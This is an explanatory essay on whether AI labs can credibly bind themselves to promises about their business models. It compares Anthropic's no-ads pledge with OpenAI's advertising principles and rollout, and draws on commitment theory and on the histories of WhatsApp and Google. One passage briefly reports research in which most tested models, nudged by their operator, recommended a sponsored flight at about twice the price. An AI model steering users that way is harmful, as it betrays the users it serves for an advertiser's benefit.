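# Can AI labs credibly bind their future selves to business-model promises?

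## What does it mean for a company to bind its future self?

The engineer Mark Smith recalls in Boing Boing's *The sad history of Livejournal* (2019) that LiveJournal, an early blogging site, had promised its users it would never include advertising. The software company Six Apart bought LiveJournal at the start of 2005, and the new managers told the staff that the site needed ads. LiveJournal introduced them in April 2006.

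Economists say a company faces a commitment problem when a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping later, and other people know this in advance. AI companies face this problem when they make public promises about how they will earn money and release their systems. They have promised to keep advertising out of their products, cap what investors can earn, leave a nonprofit in charge and hold back systems that fall below a safety standard. They also need very large sums of money and have rivals close behind, so anyone can foresee such promises becoming expensive to keep. To be believed anyway, a company needs a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or penalizes it, such as a contract with a penalty or a board seat whose holder the investors cannot dismiss.

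### Why fewer options can be worth more

Having more choices is usually better, and the social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) studies the exceptions. Its title refers to Homer's hero, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and still get home. In Verbeek's (2007) precise statement of Elster's definition, a person commits herself when she acts so that her later options are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had. A company does this if it sells its advertising business and signs an agreement never to build another, because next year's managers then cannot have the revenue even if they badly want it. A chief executive who merely resolves not to run ads has not made a commitment under this definition. Elster doubts that people can choose against what they prefer at the moment of choosing, which is why Ulysses needs the rope and cannot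 rely on his resolve.

Elster also came to think that a person binding himself is a misleading model for constitutions. He quotes his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others", and he judges this too stark but close to the truth. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Similarly, a founder who writes a no-advertising rule is mostly binding a successor, a later board and future investors, who may feel no loyalty to the rule.

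In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain by limiting their own options, because doing so changes what others expect them to do. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer's threat to walk away isn't credible. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, more than he values it, so the seller must accept the lower price or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the strength of a commitment depends on whoever has the power to release it.

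Promises work similarly, except that they are meant to reassure the other side. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a firm that creditors couldn't sue. Schelling writes that the right to be sued "is the power to make a promise".

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the problem its standard economic form, now known as time inconsistency. In one of its examples, a government that chose the best policy anew each year would cancel every patent, because the public does best if anyone may copy an invention that already exists. Inventors would expect this and stop inventing. The paper's two-period model also applies to a company. Let *x*₁ stand for what users do this year (sign up, hand over their data, build their work around the product) and *π*₂ for the company's policy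 next year. The best plan made today counts the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁, because users look ahead. By next year *x*₁ has already happened, so a manager choosing the best policy then ignores that effect. The two choices agree only if users pay no attention to future policy, or if their early actions make no difference to the company.

The argument doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott say policymakers should follow rules for some reason other than being "stupid or evil", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments, but they add that the same paradox arises for a dominant firm in its market. A company's promise may therefore still not be credible even if its managers are sincere and their successors are sensible.

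The economist Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) examines how trading partners get round this. His answer was the hostage, something of value that a party loses if it walks away. He reworked the model in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A supplier has to buy equipment that is useless for any other customer before it knows whether the buyer will take delivery. Suppose the equipment costs $10, the rest of production costs $20, and the buyer's resale value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If the buyer can cancel for free, Williamson's formulas give a break-even price of about $35.50. If the buyer forfeits $10 to the supplier on cancelling, the price drops to $30, and the buyer comes out ahead on average even after paying the forfeits.

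A good hostage, as Parisi (2017) explains, is valuable to the giver but worth little to the taker, because a taker who would enjoy keeping it has a reason to contrive a breach. Williamson illustrates this with a king who has two daughters and hands over the ugly one.

### Promises, plans and tastes

Much of what companies say about their business models is a plan or a prediction rather than a promise. A plan states what the company currently intends, and the company can honestly change it. In March 2022, Netflix's finance chief, Spencer Neumann, said that a cheaper tier with ads was "not something in our plan now" (Carpenter, 2022). A month later, Netflix was planning one (Golum, 2022). A prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as "subscriptions will cover our costs", and it can turn out false without anyone breaking a promise.

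Statements of taste bind a company even less. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he hated the idea of ads combined with AI "as an aesthetic choice". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) sets this remark beside the company's announcement of an ad test in January 2026. Altman had also called ads a last resort, which is a forecast of when they would come (Olson, *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, 2026).

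Someone who makes a promise gives up, at least in words, the freedom to change course and invites others to rely on that. OpenAI made a promise when it said that it would not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The distinction between promises and statements of plans or preferences matters because listeners tend to hear all of them as promises, so a company can gain the trust a promise would earn while staying free to change its plans.

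### How a promise ends

In an open breach, the company does what it said it would not do while the old wording still stands. A formal amendment is less conspicuous because the company first changes the wording by whatever procedure applies, then acts on the new version without breaking the promise. People who relied on the old wording may be no better off than after a breach. An escape clause makes this easier still, because its wording lets the company change or leave the promise without breaking it.

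A company can reinterpret a promise by keeping its words and changing what they mean. Smith remembers LiveJournal's promise as no ads on the site, ever. Six Apart said in ClickZ's *LiveJournal Opens Door to Advertisers* that the founder had promised never to *force* users to see ads. If that was the real wording, the company could argue that it kept its word, since nobody had to display ads on a journal and paying customers saw none. But the scheme did not fully fit even that wording, because free users and casual visitors saw ads on the main site and on sponsored journals, according to Pelican Crossing's *Adblogging* (2006). Schelling wrote that a negotiator who has to retreat needs a "rationalized reinterpretation" of the original commitment, preferably one that persuades the other side too.

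A new owner can end a promise it never made. WhatsApp's founders resisted ads for years, sold the company to Meta in 2014 and had both left by 2018; Meta put ads in the app in June 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A product can also change so that the promise's wording no longer covers it. For example, a company might promise to keep ads out of its chatbot's answers and three years later sell an agent that shops for users. If a retailer paid to be the agent's default shop, the arrangement would be very like an ad, but it would not break the promise as worded because it would not appear in an answer.

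### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

These endings call for different protections, so it helps to put the same questions to every arrangement:

1. What exactly does the promise cover?
2. Who can change it?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. What does breaking it cost?

Deciding what a promise should cover is hard because two parts of Schelling's advice can conflict. He thought that a commitment holds best when it rests on a principle, but also that vague limits invite both sides to pretend nobody has crossed them. "No one may pay to influence what our systems recommend" would still apply if a company moved from a chatbot to a shopping agent, but people could argue about what counts as influence. A list of banned ad formats is clearer but soon goes out of date.

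Someone who makes a promise may gain by strengthening the people who could punish them for breaking it. Notes at adambrown.info on a paper by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast describe medieval rulers who had reason to encourage merchant guilds, because organised traders could believe a ruler's guarantee of their safety. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which is hard to reconcile with some historians' view that they were simply cartels.

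The weakest kind of promise is a single sentence on a company's blog, such as "We will never show advertising in our assistant." This covers only the assistant, so the company could still put ads on its search page. It clearly rules out banner ads, but it is unclear whether it rules out commissions on things the assistant recommends. The managers who wrote the post can edit or delete it at any time, without a vote or notice. The promise is also hard to enforce, because readers have no contract that contains it and a consumer regulator might or might not take an interest. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, calls OpenAI's assurance that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers "a marketing pitch, not an obligation".

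That leaves damage to reputation as the penalty for a breach. Schelling thought that a pledge of reputation could be powerful, but only where both the pledge and the outcome are public. The blog post meets this condition fairly well, since users would notice ads in the assistant within hours. OpenAI's pledge about time spent meets it less well, because outsiders can hardly measure what engineers are tuning a model to do. Schelling borrows the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a jewellery shop's plate-glass window, which anyone can break but not without an uproar. A bare post gives roughly that kind of protection, and its strength depends on how many people are watching and whether they can switch to another product.

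### The case for leaving room

Binding can also do harm. Netflix dropped its resistance to ads after its first quarterly loss of subscribers since 2011, as Next TV's *Never Say Never* reported. In late 2022 Reed Hastings, its co-chief executive, said he had been wrong about advertising and wished the company had switched a few years earlier, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Expanding Previews as Ad Tier Gets Up and Running* (2022). If Netflix's charter had ruled out ads, the company would have faced a shrinking audience without the cheaper product he came to think customers wanted. Freedom to change can favour users as well. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced ads in 2024 and has since abandoned them for fear of losing users' trust, Futurism reports, which it could not have done if it had been locked into advertising.

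The Book of Daniel contains an old warning about rules that nobody can repeal. Officials talk King Darius into signing a decree aimed at Daniel. The king regrets it the same day, but he cannot repeal it and has to send Daniel to the lions. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who cites the book as evidence that the Persian kings had no power to undo a law once they had established it.

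Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to keep him tied up or the one now shouting for release. Homer's crew could trust the original order because Circe had told Ulysses in advance what the Sirens do. A company's directors have no such warning. When managers ask to drop a promise, they may have found a real flaw in it or they may just want the money, and they will probably offer the same reasons either way.

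Long commercial contracts include procedures for handling problems the parties did not foresee. Williamson reproduces a clause from a thirty-two-year coal supply agreement in which the parties admit that their contract will have defects. Either side may file a written claim of inequity, and a price more than ten percent above or below the market price counts as hardship. The two sides then have sixty days to agree on a remedy before the matter goes to arbitration, and neither can simply leave.

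Kydland and Prescott wanted comparable rules for governments, simple enough that everyone can see a departure from them and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. A manager who needs advertising revenue this quarter gains nothing from such a delayed change, while one who has found that a rule hurts customers can tolerate the wait. The exception for emergencies is a weakness, since a company that is short of cash will certainly call it an emergency. For a promise to be hard to drop for bad reasons but possible to change for good ones, someone other than the managers under pressure has to judge the reasons.

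## What have AI labs promised about making money?

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it would start testing ads and published five principles to govern them. On 4 February Anthropic announced that its competing assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. The first ads appeared in ChatGPT on 9 February. AI labs have made other promises about money, such as OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns, but promises about ads are the easiest to check because anyone with a free account can look.

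### Anthropic's promise of no ads

Anthropic's main promise in *Claude is a space to think* is that "Claude will remain ad-free." Anthropic says that users will not see "sponsored" links next to their conversations, advertisers will not influence what Claude writes, and Claude will not include third-party product placements that users "did not ask for". The third exclusion needs that qualifier because someone who asks which running shoes to buy wants to read about particular shoes. If a shoe company paid for a mention in that answer, the deal would not violate the third exclusion, because the user did ask, but it would violate the second.

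Anthropic argues that people tell an assistant more than they type into a search box. It says its analysis of anonymised conversations found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. A company with no ad income has no stake in whether the conversation turns to stress, habits or a new mattress, while a company that sells ads would like it to end in a purchase. Anthropic thinks ads in a separate box would also do harm, because they reward a company for keeping people chatting even though the most useful exchange may be short.

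Anthropic concedes that more transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but rejects them because advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as companies build them into revenue targets and product plans. It cites no cases of this. Anthropic doesn't trust a company that sells a few tasteful ads this year to stop there, so it promises to sell none, which makes any breach obvious. But the same argument applies to Anthropic. If it expects revenue targets to weaken a limit on ads, it should expect them to weaken a promise of no ads too, unless something other than its managers' resolve protects that promise.

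The largest gap in the pledge concerns shopping. Anthropic wants Claude to help users find, compare and buy products, and to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, which it calls agentic commerce. It requires that the user, never an advertiser, start these transactions, but the rule leaves open who may pay Anthropic. Suppose a user asks Claude to book a hotel and the hotel pays Anthropic a commission. The user started the transaction and saw no sponsored link. If every hotel paid the same rate, Anthropic would gain little from steering the choice, but if rates differed, it would have the sort of mixed motive described in the sleep example. Anthropic says that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer and that it would "like to preserve that", but it states this as a hope. The company also doesn't say whether the pledge covers other firms that build chatbots on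 its models and might want to run ads in them.

Anthropic hopes to widen access without ads, through discounts for nonprofits and perhaps cheaper subscriptions. It also left itself room to change the policy, saying that if it ever has to rethink it, it will "be transparent about our reasons for doing so". This commits the company to explaining a change, but it sets no waiting period and gives nobody outside the company a say, so it binds Anthropic much less than the coal contract Williamson reproduced bound its parties.

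In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, about fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, from metered use of its models and from subscriptions. According to Rijo, the filing contains no ad tier, no sponsored answers and no product for targeting audiences, and gives no sign that the company intends to sell ads. These omissions do not commit Anthropic to staying out of advertising in later years.

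The filing suggests that the pledge has cost Anthropic little so far. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and made an operating profit in the second quarter. But Rijo counts at least $269 billion that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing over the coming years. If sales growth slowed while those bills came due, Anthropic would have a reason to revisit its approach. By then it would also have public shareholders, whose influence will depend on its share classes.

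### How OpenAI came to sell ads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly for years that he disliked ads, but he didn't rule them out. In 2023 he told US legislators that the company might run ads one day, although he preferred subscriptions, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*. In his best-known remarks on the subject, at Harvard's Memorial Church, he called ads a last resort. Later accounts disagree about the month of the talk, but Harvard Magazine (2024), which covered the visit, dates it to 1 May 2024. DT Next's *For whose sake* quotes him as also saying that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". Anthropic made a similar argument two years later.

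By June 2025, Altman was saying on OpenAI's podcast that he was not totally against ads. In December, according to PPC Land, reports emerged that OpenAI's models could give sponsored content priority in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had put off announcing ads for months, and on 2 December it issued a "code red" order that shifted resources to improving its products. When it announced ads in January, Altman had not broken a promise, because he had only stated a preference.

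OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they widen access. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a panel at Davos that the company was pursuing AGI for everyone and "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people in all areas.) Ads would pay for fewer limits on the free service and on ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan. The company also needed the money. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its projected capital spending at $115 billion by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) links the decision to a possible stock-market listing.

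Some theory supports the access argument. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a single platform that chooses how good its answers are, how many ads to show and what to charge for subscriptions. Ads make the service less valuable to users, but a better service makes each ad worth more. When the platform offers plans with and without ads, ad revenue can pay for useful service to people who would get none if the platform sold only subscriptions. Other users lose because ads make the middle plans worse, and the platform can charge premium customers more for the same ad-free plan when their alternatives are poorer. Ji and colleagues also find that consumers may do best under a moderate cap on ads, because a ban removes the funding, while a platform with no limit shows enough ads to degrade the service. None of OpenAI's five principles limits how many ads it may show.

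### From a test to a billion dollars

OpenAI's January post, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), listed its advertising principles as mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. The ad test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. PPC Land reports that within six weeks sales were running at $100 million a year and more than 600 advertisers had joined. The minimum commitment for an advertiser fell from $200,000 to $50,000, and in May OpenAI opened a self-service tool to small businesses.

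Ads next reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, and 31 European countries later that month. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reported $1 billion in annualised ad revenue (the recent rate of sales scaled up to a full year). That is ten times the March rate and about a twentieth of OpenAI's total 2025 revenue. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers as recently as late August.

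The ads also changed from their original form, a labelled box at the bottom of an answer. In October OpenAI announced picture ads that would appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the format as filling the processing time between prompts. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that wider ad units and ads with several images followed later that month. The marketing-software firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026).

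Anthropic predicted this expansion, but OpenAI had announced it in advance. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the programme to support new formats, objectives and buying models. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, read that sentence next to the pledges and commented, "Truck, meet wide open hole." OpenAI's post separated the parts of its promise that it expected to change from those that "will always remain true", which it listed at the end as independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users.

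### OpenAI's principles and its conduct

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it always labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers. Independent evidence supports the second promise. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran more than 127,000 conversations from 91 simulated accounts, which produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they found the ads clearly separated from the text of the answers.

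It is much harder to see whether the answers themselves shift. A researcher would have to compare answers to the same question with and without an interested advertiser, and would need to know which advertisers were bidding. An operator could certainly shift the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a soft nudge from the operator. The paper also found that users could nearly eliminate the effect with a short request. There is no evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT any such nudge, but outsiders have only its word that it does not.

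*Conversation privacy.* OpenAI promises to keep conversations private "from advertisers" and never to sell users' data, but its own ad system reads the conversations. A custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. At launch, the system also used past chats. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote at the end of August that the ads were based only on the current conversation, but OpenAI said the same day that the system may use more, depending on the country and the user's settings.

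OpenAI has also begun to exchange data with other companies. The Keyword reports that, under its US privacy policy of 30 April, OpenAI receives purchase records from advertisers to measure whether ads worked, and passes cookie and device identifiers to marketing partners. Marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can opt out. In October the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs and aim ads at the ChatGPT users who matched. OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target it, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. The 25,000-user minimum is consistent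 with OpenAI's February promise to prevent "narrow ads targeting".

Advertisers don't read anyone's chats under any of these arrangements, so OpenAI has kept the promise as written. But a user would be wrong to take it to mean that nobody would use a conversation to sell things, or that no identifier would leave the company.

*Choice and control.* OpenAI says it will "always offer a way to not see ads", including an ad-free paid tier. It has kept this promise. Plus, Pro and Enterprise carry no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. But the promise requires only one ad-free paid plan, so OpenAI could put ads in Plus without breaking it as long as Pro stayed ad-free. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* made the same point in January. Customers on the paid Go plan already see ads.

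OpenAI at first showed ads in ChatGPT only to logged-in adults. In late April ads started to reach logged-out users, as AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reported. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads may now reach logged-out users, expanding available ad inventory* pointed out that OpenAI's site still said otherwise, although a spokesperson had said in February that the change would come eventually. The change also weakened a safeguard for children. OpenAI had promised to show no ads "in accounts" where the user says they are under 18 or the company predicts that they are, but a logged-out visitor has no account. OpenAI may screen these visitors some other way, but the promise as worded does not require it.

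OpenAI had also kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but it promised this only "during our test". By August it allowed some health and finance advertisers and had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Accepting health advertisers does not necessarily mean placing ads beside conversations about illness. In October OpenAI said its placement checks still help keep ads out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations, as summarised in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

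*Long-term value.* OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. AdExchanger reports that Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, made a similar point at the Cannes advertising festival in June, saying that consumers want usefulness. OpenAI's pricing gives this some support. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so an extra hour of idle chat earns little by itself. But longer use creates more places to put an ad. OpenAI says users' trust has stayed strong, but it is relying on its own measures.

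*Mission alignment.* OpenAI says it pursues advertising only to support its mission of benefiting everyone and to make AI more accessible. Almost any ad programme could meet that description. The four researchers' audit is indirectly relevant because simulated accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with odds of seeing an ad 0.98 times as high. If that ratio held steadily, an income $50,000 higher would cut the odds to a little over a third of their original level. The audit cannot explain the pattern, which might come from advertisers' choices, the system's estimates of who is worth reaching or differences in what the accounts asked about. If the pattern holds for real users, the people for whom ads are meant to make AI more accessible also see the most ads.

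### What the rivals have said

Other large companies have promised less. Two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google said only that it had no current plans for ads in its assistant, Gemini (Fortune, 2026). It already showed ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google put these ads on desktop computers in May 2025 and had reached eleven more countries by December. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Google allows ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the summaries. Google gives up little revenue by keeping ads out of Gemini while it can still show them in search.

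Microsoft sells ad formats designed for its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise the ads it shows them, as Ji and colleagues note. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that he planned to put ads in the answers of Grok, xAI's assistant, which OpenAI has ruled out for ChatGPT. None of these companies has made a promise like Anthropic's, so Anthropic cannot count on its competitors to show similar restraint.

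### The four questions

The two promises differ most on the first and last questions.

| | Anthropic's pledge | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does it cover? | All ads in Claude; unclear on commissions and on other firms' products | How ads behave: separate from answers, no chats for advertisers, one ad-free paid plan; no limit on their number |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic, if it explains why | OpenAI, which says formats will change and the core will not |
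| Who can enforce it? | The post names nobody | The posts name nobody |
| What does breaking it cost? | Users would see ads at once, and critics could quote Anthropic's own argument | Users would see ads in Plus at once, but might never detect a slanted answer |

Anthropic's promise is easier to check than OpenAI's because it is nearly absolute. A single sponsored link would show that Anthropic had broken it, whereas it would take an experiment to show that ads influence ChatGPT's answers. The exception is commerce, where a commission on a hotel booking would be as hard to detect as that influence.

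OpenAI's promise has been tested harder, because the company has been selling ads under its principles since February and its sales teams have had a strong incentive to push the limits. Most of the changes since then involve things the principles never covered or covered only during a trial. OpenAI may have drafted the principles carefully, or it may have promised only what it intended and was able to keep. Either way, its specific commitments, such as the ad-free paid plan, deserve more weight than its general ones about mission and trust.

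Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, and it has not yet faced a comparable choice between keeping its pledge and paying its bills. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's ad-free status will also prove temporary, reasoning that a company can win users with an ad-free product and then reverse course, as Altman changed his mind about ads. Altman's change of mind is weak evidence about Anthropic, which, unlike him, made a written promise. But the incentive Forrester describes is real, and nothing in the pledge removes it.

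## What became of similar promises by earlier technology companies?

Several older technology companies have had to choose between a promise like Anthropic's and more revenue. WhatsApp and Netflix refused ads for years and then sold them. Google dropped a limit on how it used people's browsing records. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, could not keep the safeguards it had announced. Wikipedia and the messaging app Signal still refuse ads.

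### WhatsApp

Jan Koum and Brian Acton started WhatsApp in 2009 after years at Yahoo, where they had worked on selling ads. Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" Their investor, Sequoia Capital, wrote in *WhatsApp Milestone* that in January 2011 the app had more than a dozen direct competitors, all supported by advertising. WhatsApp instead gave users a free year and then charged them a dollar a year.

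Koum explained the policy in a post called "Why we don't sell ads", which Threema's *Online Ads and Data Privacy* (2025) dates to 18 June 2012. He argued that a company that sells ads puts much of its engineering effort into collecting data, and that "when advertising is involved you the user are the product". The full text, reprinted in Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014), gives the founders' reasons and tastes but contains no promise about the future. But WhatsApp showed new users a link to the post when they installed the app, and many must have taken it as a promise.

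On 19 February 2014 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $16 billion for WhatsApp, plus $3 billion in stock for its founders and employees. The same day, WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum promised users that nothing would change for them and that they could "still count on absolutely no ads interrupting your communication", in a post reprinted by Gadgets 360. Facebook (2014) said that WhatsApp would continue to operate independently. Sequoia Capital wrote that Facebook had assured the founders the app would remain ad free, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and Koum agreed advertising was the wrong way to make money from it, according to Axios' *Privacy concerns caused WhatsApp founders to leave Facebook* (2018).

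The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, did not believe the assurances. It urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition regulator, to block WhatsApp's sale to Facebook because Facebook incorporates user data from the companies it buys (EPIC 2014). Koum replied on 17 March in a WhatsApp post, *Setting the record straight*, writing, "Our principles will not change." He also listed things WhatsApp did not collect, such as users' names, birthdays and locations, and said "we really have no plans to change that". The post's tone made it hard to tell this statement of current plans from the promise about principles.

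WhatsApp's founders did negotiate an enforceable right for themselves. They could leave early and still receive their unvested shares if Facebook undertook "additional monetization initiatives" such as ads, according to Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation in the news*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2014), filed when the sale closed, lists Koum's terms as a seat on Facebook's board, a salary of $1 a year and 24,853,468 restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time only if the holder stays on. If he resigned "for good reason", all the remaining units would vest at once.

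This clause works a little like one of Williamson's hostages, since Facebook would lose something if it brought in ads. But it paid the founders to leave and did nothing to keep ads out once they had gone, and users could not invoke it. The penalty also shrank over time. Under the schedule in the filing, a fifth of Koum's units vested in November 2015, two-fifths over the following two years and the last two-fifths during 2018. Each quarter left fewer units to accelerate, so Facebook could avoid the penalty by waiting until the end of 2018. According to Newser, the clause applied only if the founders still worked there when the new way of making money took effect, so pressure to accept ads did not trigger it.

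Facebook was probably under pressure to earn more from WhatsApp from the start because of the price it paid. WhatsApp was earning about $20 million a year in fees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion, or some 950 years of revenue. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton told a Stanford class in 2019 that a billion users paying a dollar each would bring in a billion dollars a year, but that Google and Facebook "want multibillions" (Sherman 2019, *WhatsApp Co-Founder Brian Acton Repeats Call to Delete Facebook*).

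In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its one-dollar fee. Fortune (2016) reported that the company found it too difficult to collect from so many people, many of whom had no debit or credit card. Koum said the app would stay free of ads and seek income from businesses that wanted to reach their customers. In 2012, when people asked why WhatsApp charged, he had answered, "Have you considered the alternative?", meaning advertising. Dropping the fee broke no promise about advertising, but it removed the income that was supposed to replace ad revenue.

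On 25 August 2016 WhatsApp told users that it would connect their phone numbers with Facebook's systems, so that Facebook could show them "more relevant ads" on Facebook. It still promised an experience without "third-party banner ads and spam", a narrower promise than Koum's "absolutely no ads". It asked users to tap "Agree" and offered them some control over the sharing. EPIC (2016) and another privacy group complained to the FTC about the transfer of data that WhatsApp had already collected, and European regulators also acted.

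Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, pressed for more revenue and rejected the founders' other ideas as insufficient. Acton resigned in September 2017. He tried to use the early-vesting clause but gave up when Facebook indicated it would fight him, which cost him about $900 million in stock (Sherman puts it at $850 million). Koum announced his departure the following April. The Wall Street Journal expected him to leave behind more than two million unvested shares, worth about $400 million, according to extracts in *Behind the Messy, Expensive Split Between Facebook and WhatsApp’s Founders* (pbokelly, 2018). That fits the filing, under which a tenth of his grant, about 2.5 million units, would still have been outstanding after mid-August.

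The penalty fell on WhatsApp's two founders, who wanted to keep the promise, instead of on those who broke it. Their sacrifice did not change who controlled the app. Acton told the Stanford class that he had held only a minority stake before the sale and had employees and investors to think about. "I didn't have the full clout to say no if I wanted to," he said.

Ads still took a long time to arrive. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2020 that Facebook had shelved a plan to put them in Status, WhatsApp's feature for disappearing photos and videos. On 16 June 2025, WhatsApp (2025) announced ads in Status, along with paid promotion for its public channels. WhatsApp said these would appear only on the Updates tab, which 1.5 billion people used each day, and that people who used the app only to chat would notice no difference. It said it had been talking for years about a business "that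 does not interrupt your personal chats". MarketBeat reported that, at the start of 2026, Meta expected to finish the rollout that year.

In 2014, WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum promised no ads "interrupting your communication". Meta can argue that it has kept this promise as worded, because an ad between two Status updates interrupts nobody's conversation. It could not say the same of the note on Koum's desk, which ruled out ads altogether.

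WhatsApp introduced ads almost thirteen years after the 2012 post and more than eleven years after its sale to Facebook. That was a long time for users to go without ads under an owner that made nearly all its money from them. It is uncertain how much the promise contributed, because Facebook also had commercial reasons to let the app grow before selling ads in it.

### Google

Before they founded Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted that "advertising funded search engines will be inherently biased towards the advertisers". They made the prediction as graduate students at Stanford, in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, the top result was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. They thought a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that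 page to its advertisers. They wanted at least one competitive search engine to remain in the academic world.

Google began selling search ads in 2000. This broke no promise, because "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" (1998) predicted how ad-funded search engines would behave and did not say what Google's founders would do. The founders made their commitment in a 2004 letter, when Google sold shares to the public. They wrote that Google would label its ads and that its search results were "unbiased and objective, and we do not accept payment for them". OpenAI now says something close to this about ChatGPT's answers. In 2012 Google turned its free product search into Google Shopping, where merchants pay to appear. Google could fairly label those listings as ads, so it kept its promise as written, but shoppers there now saw only merchants that had paid.

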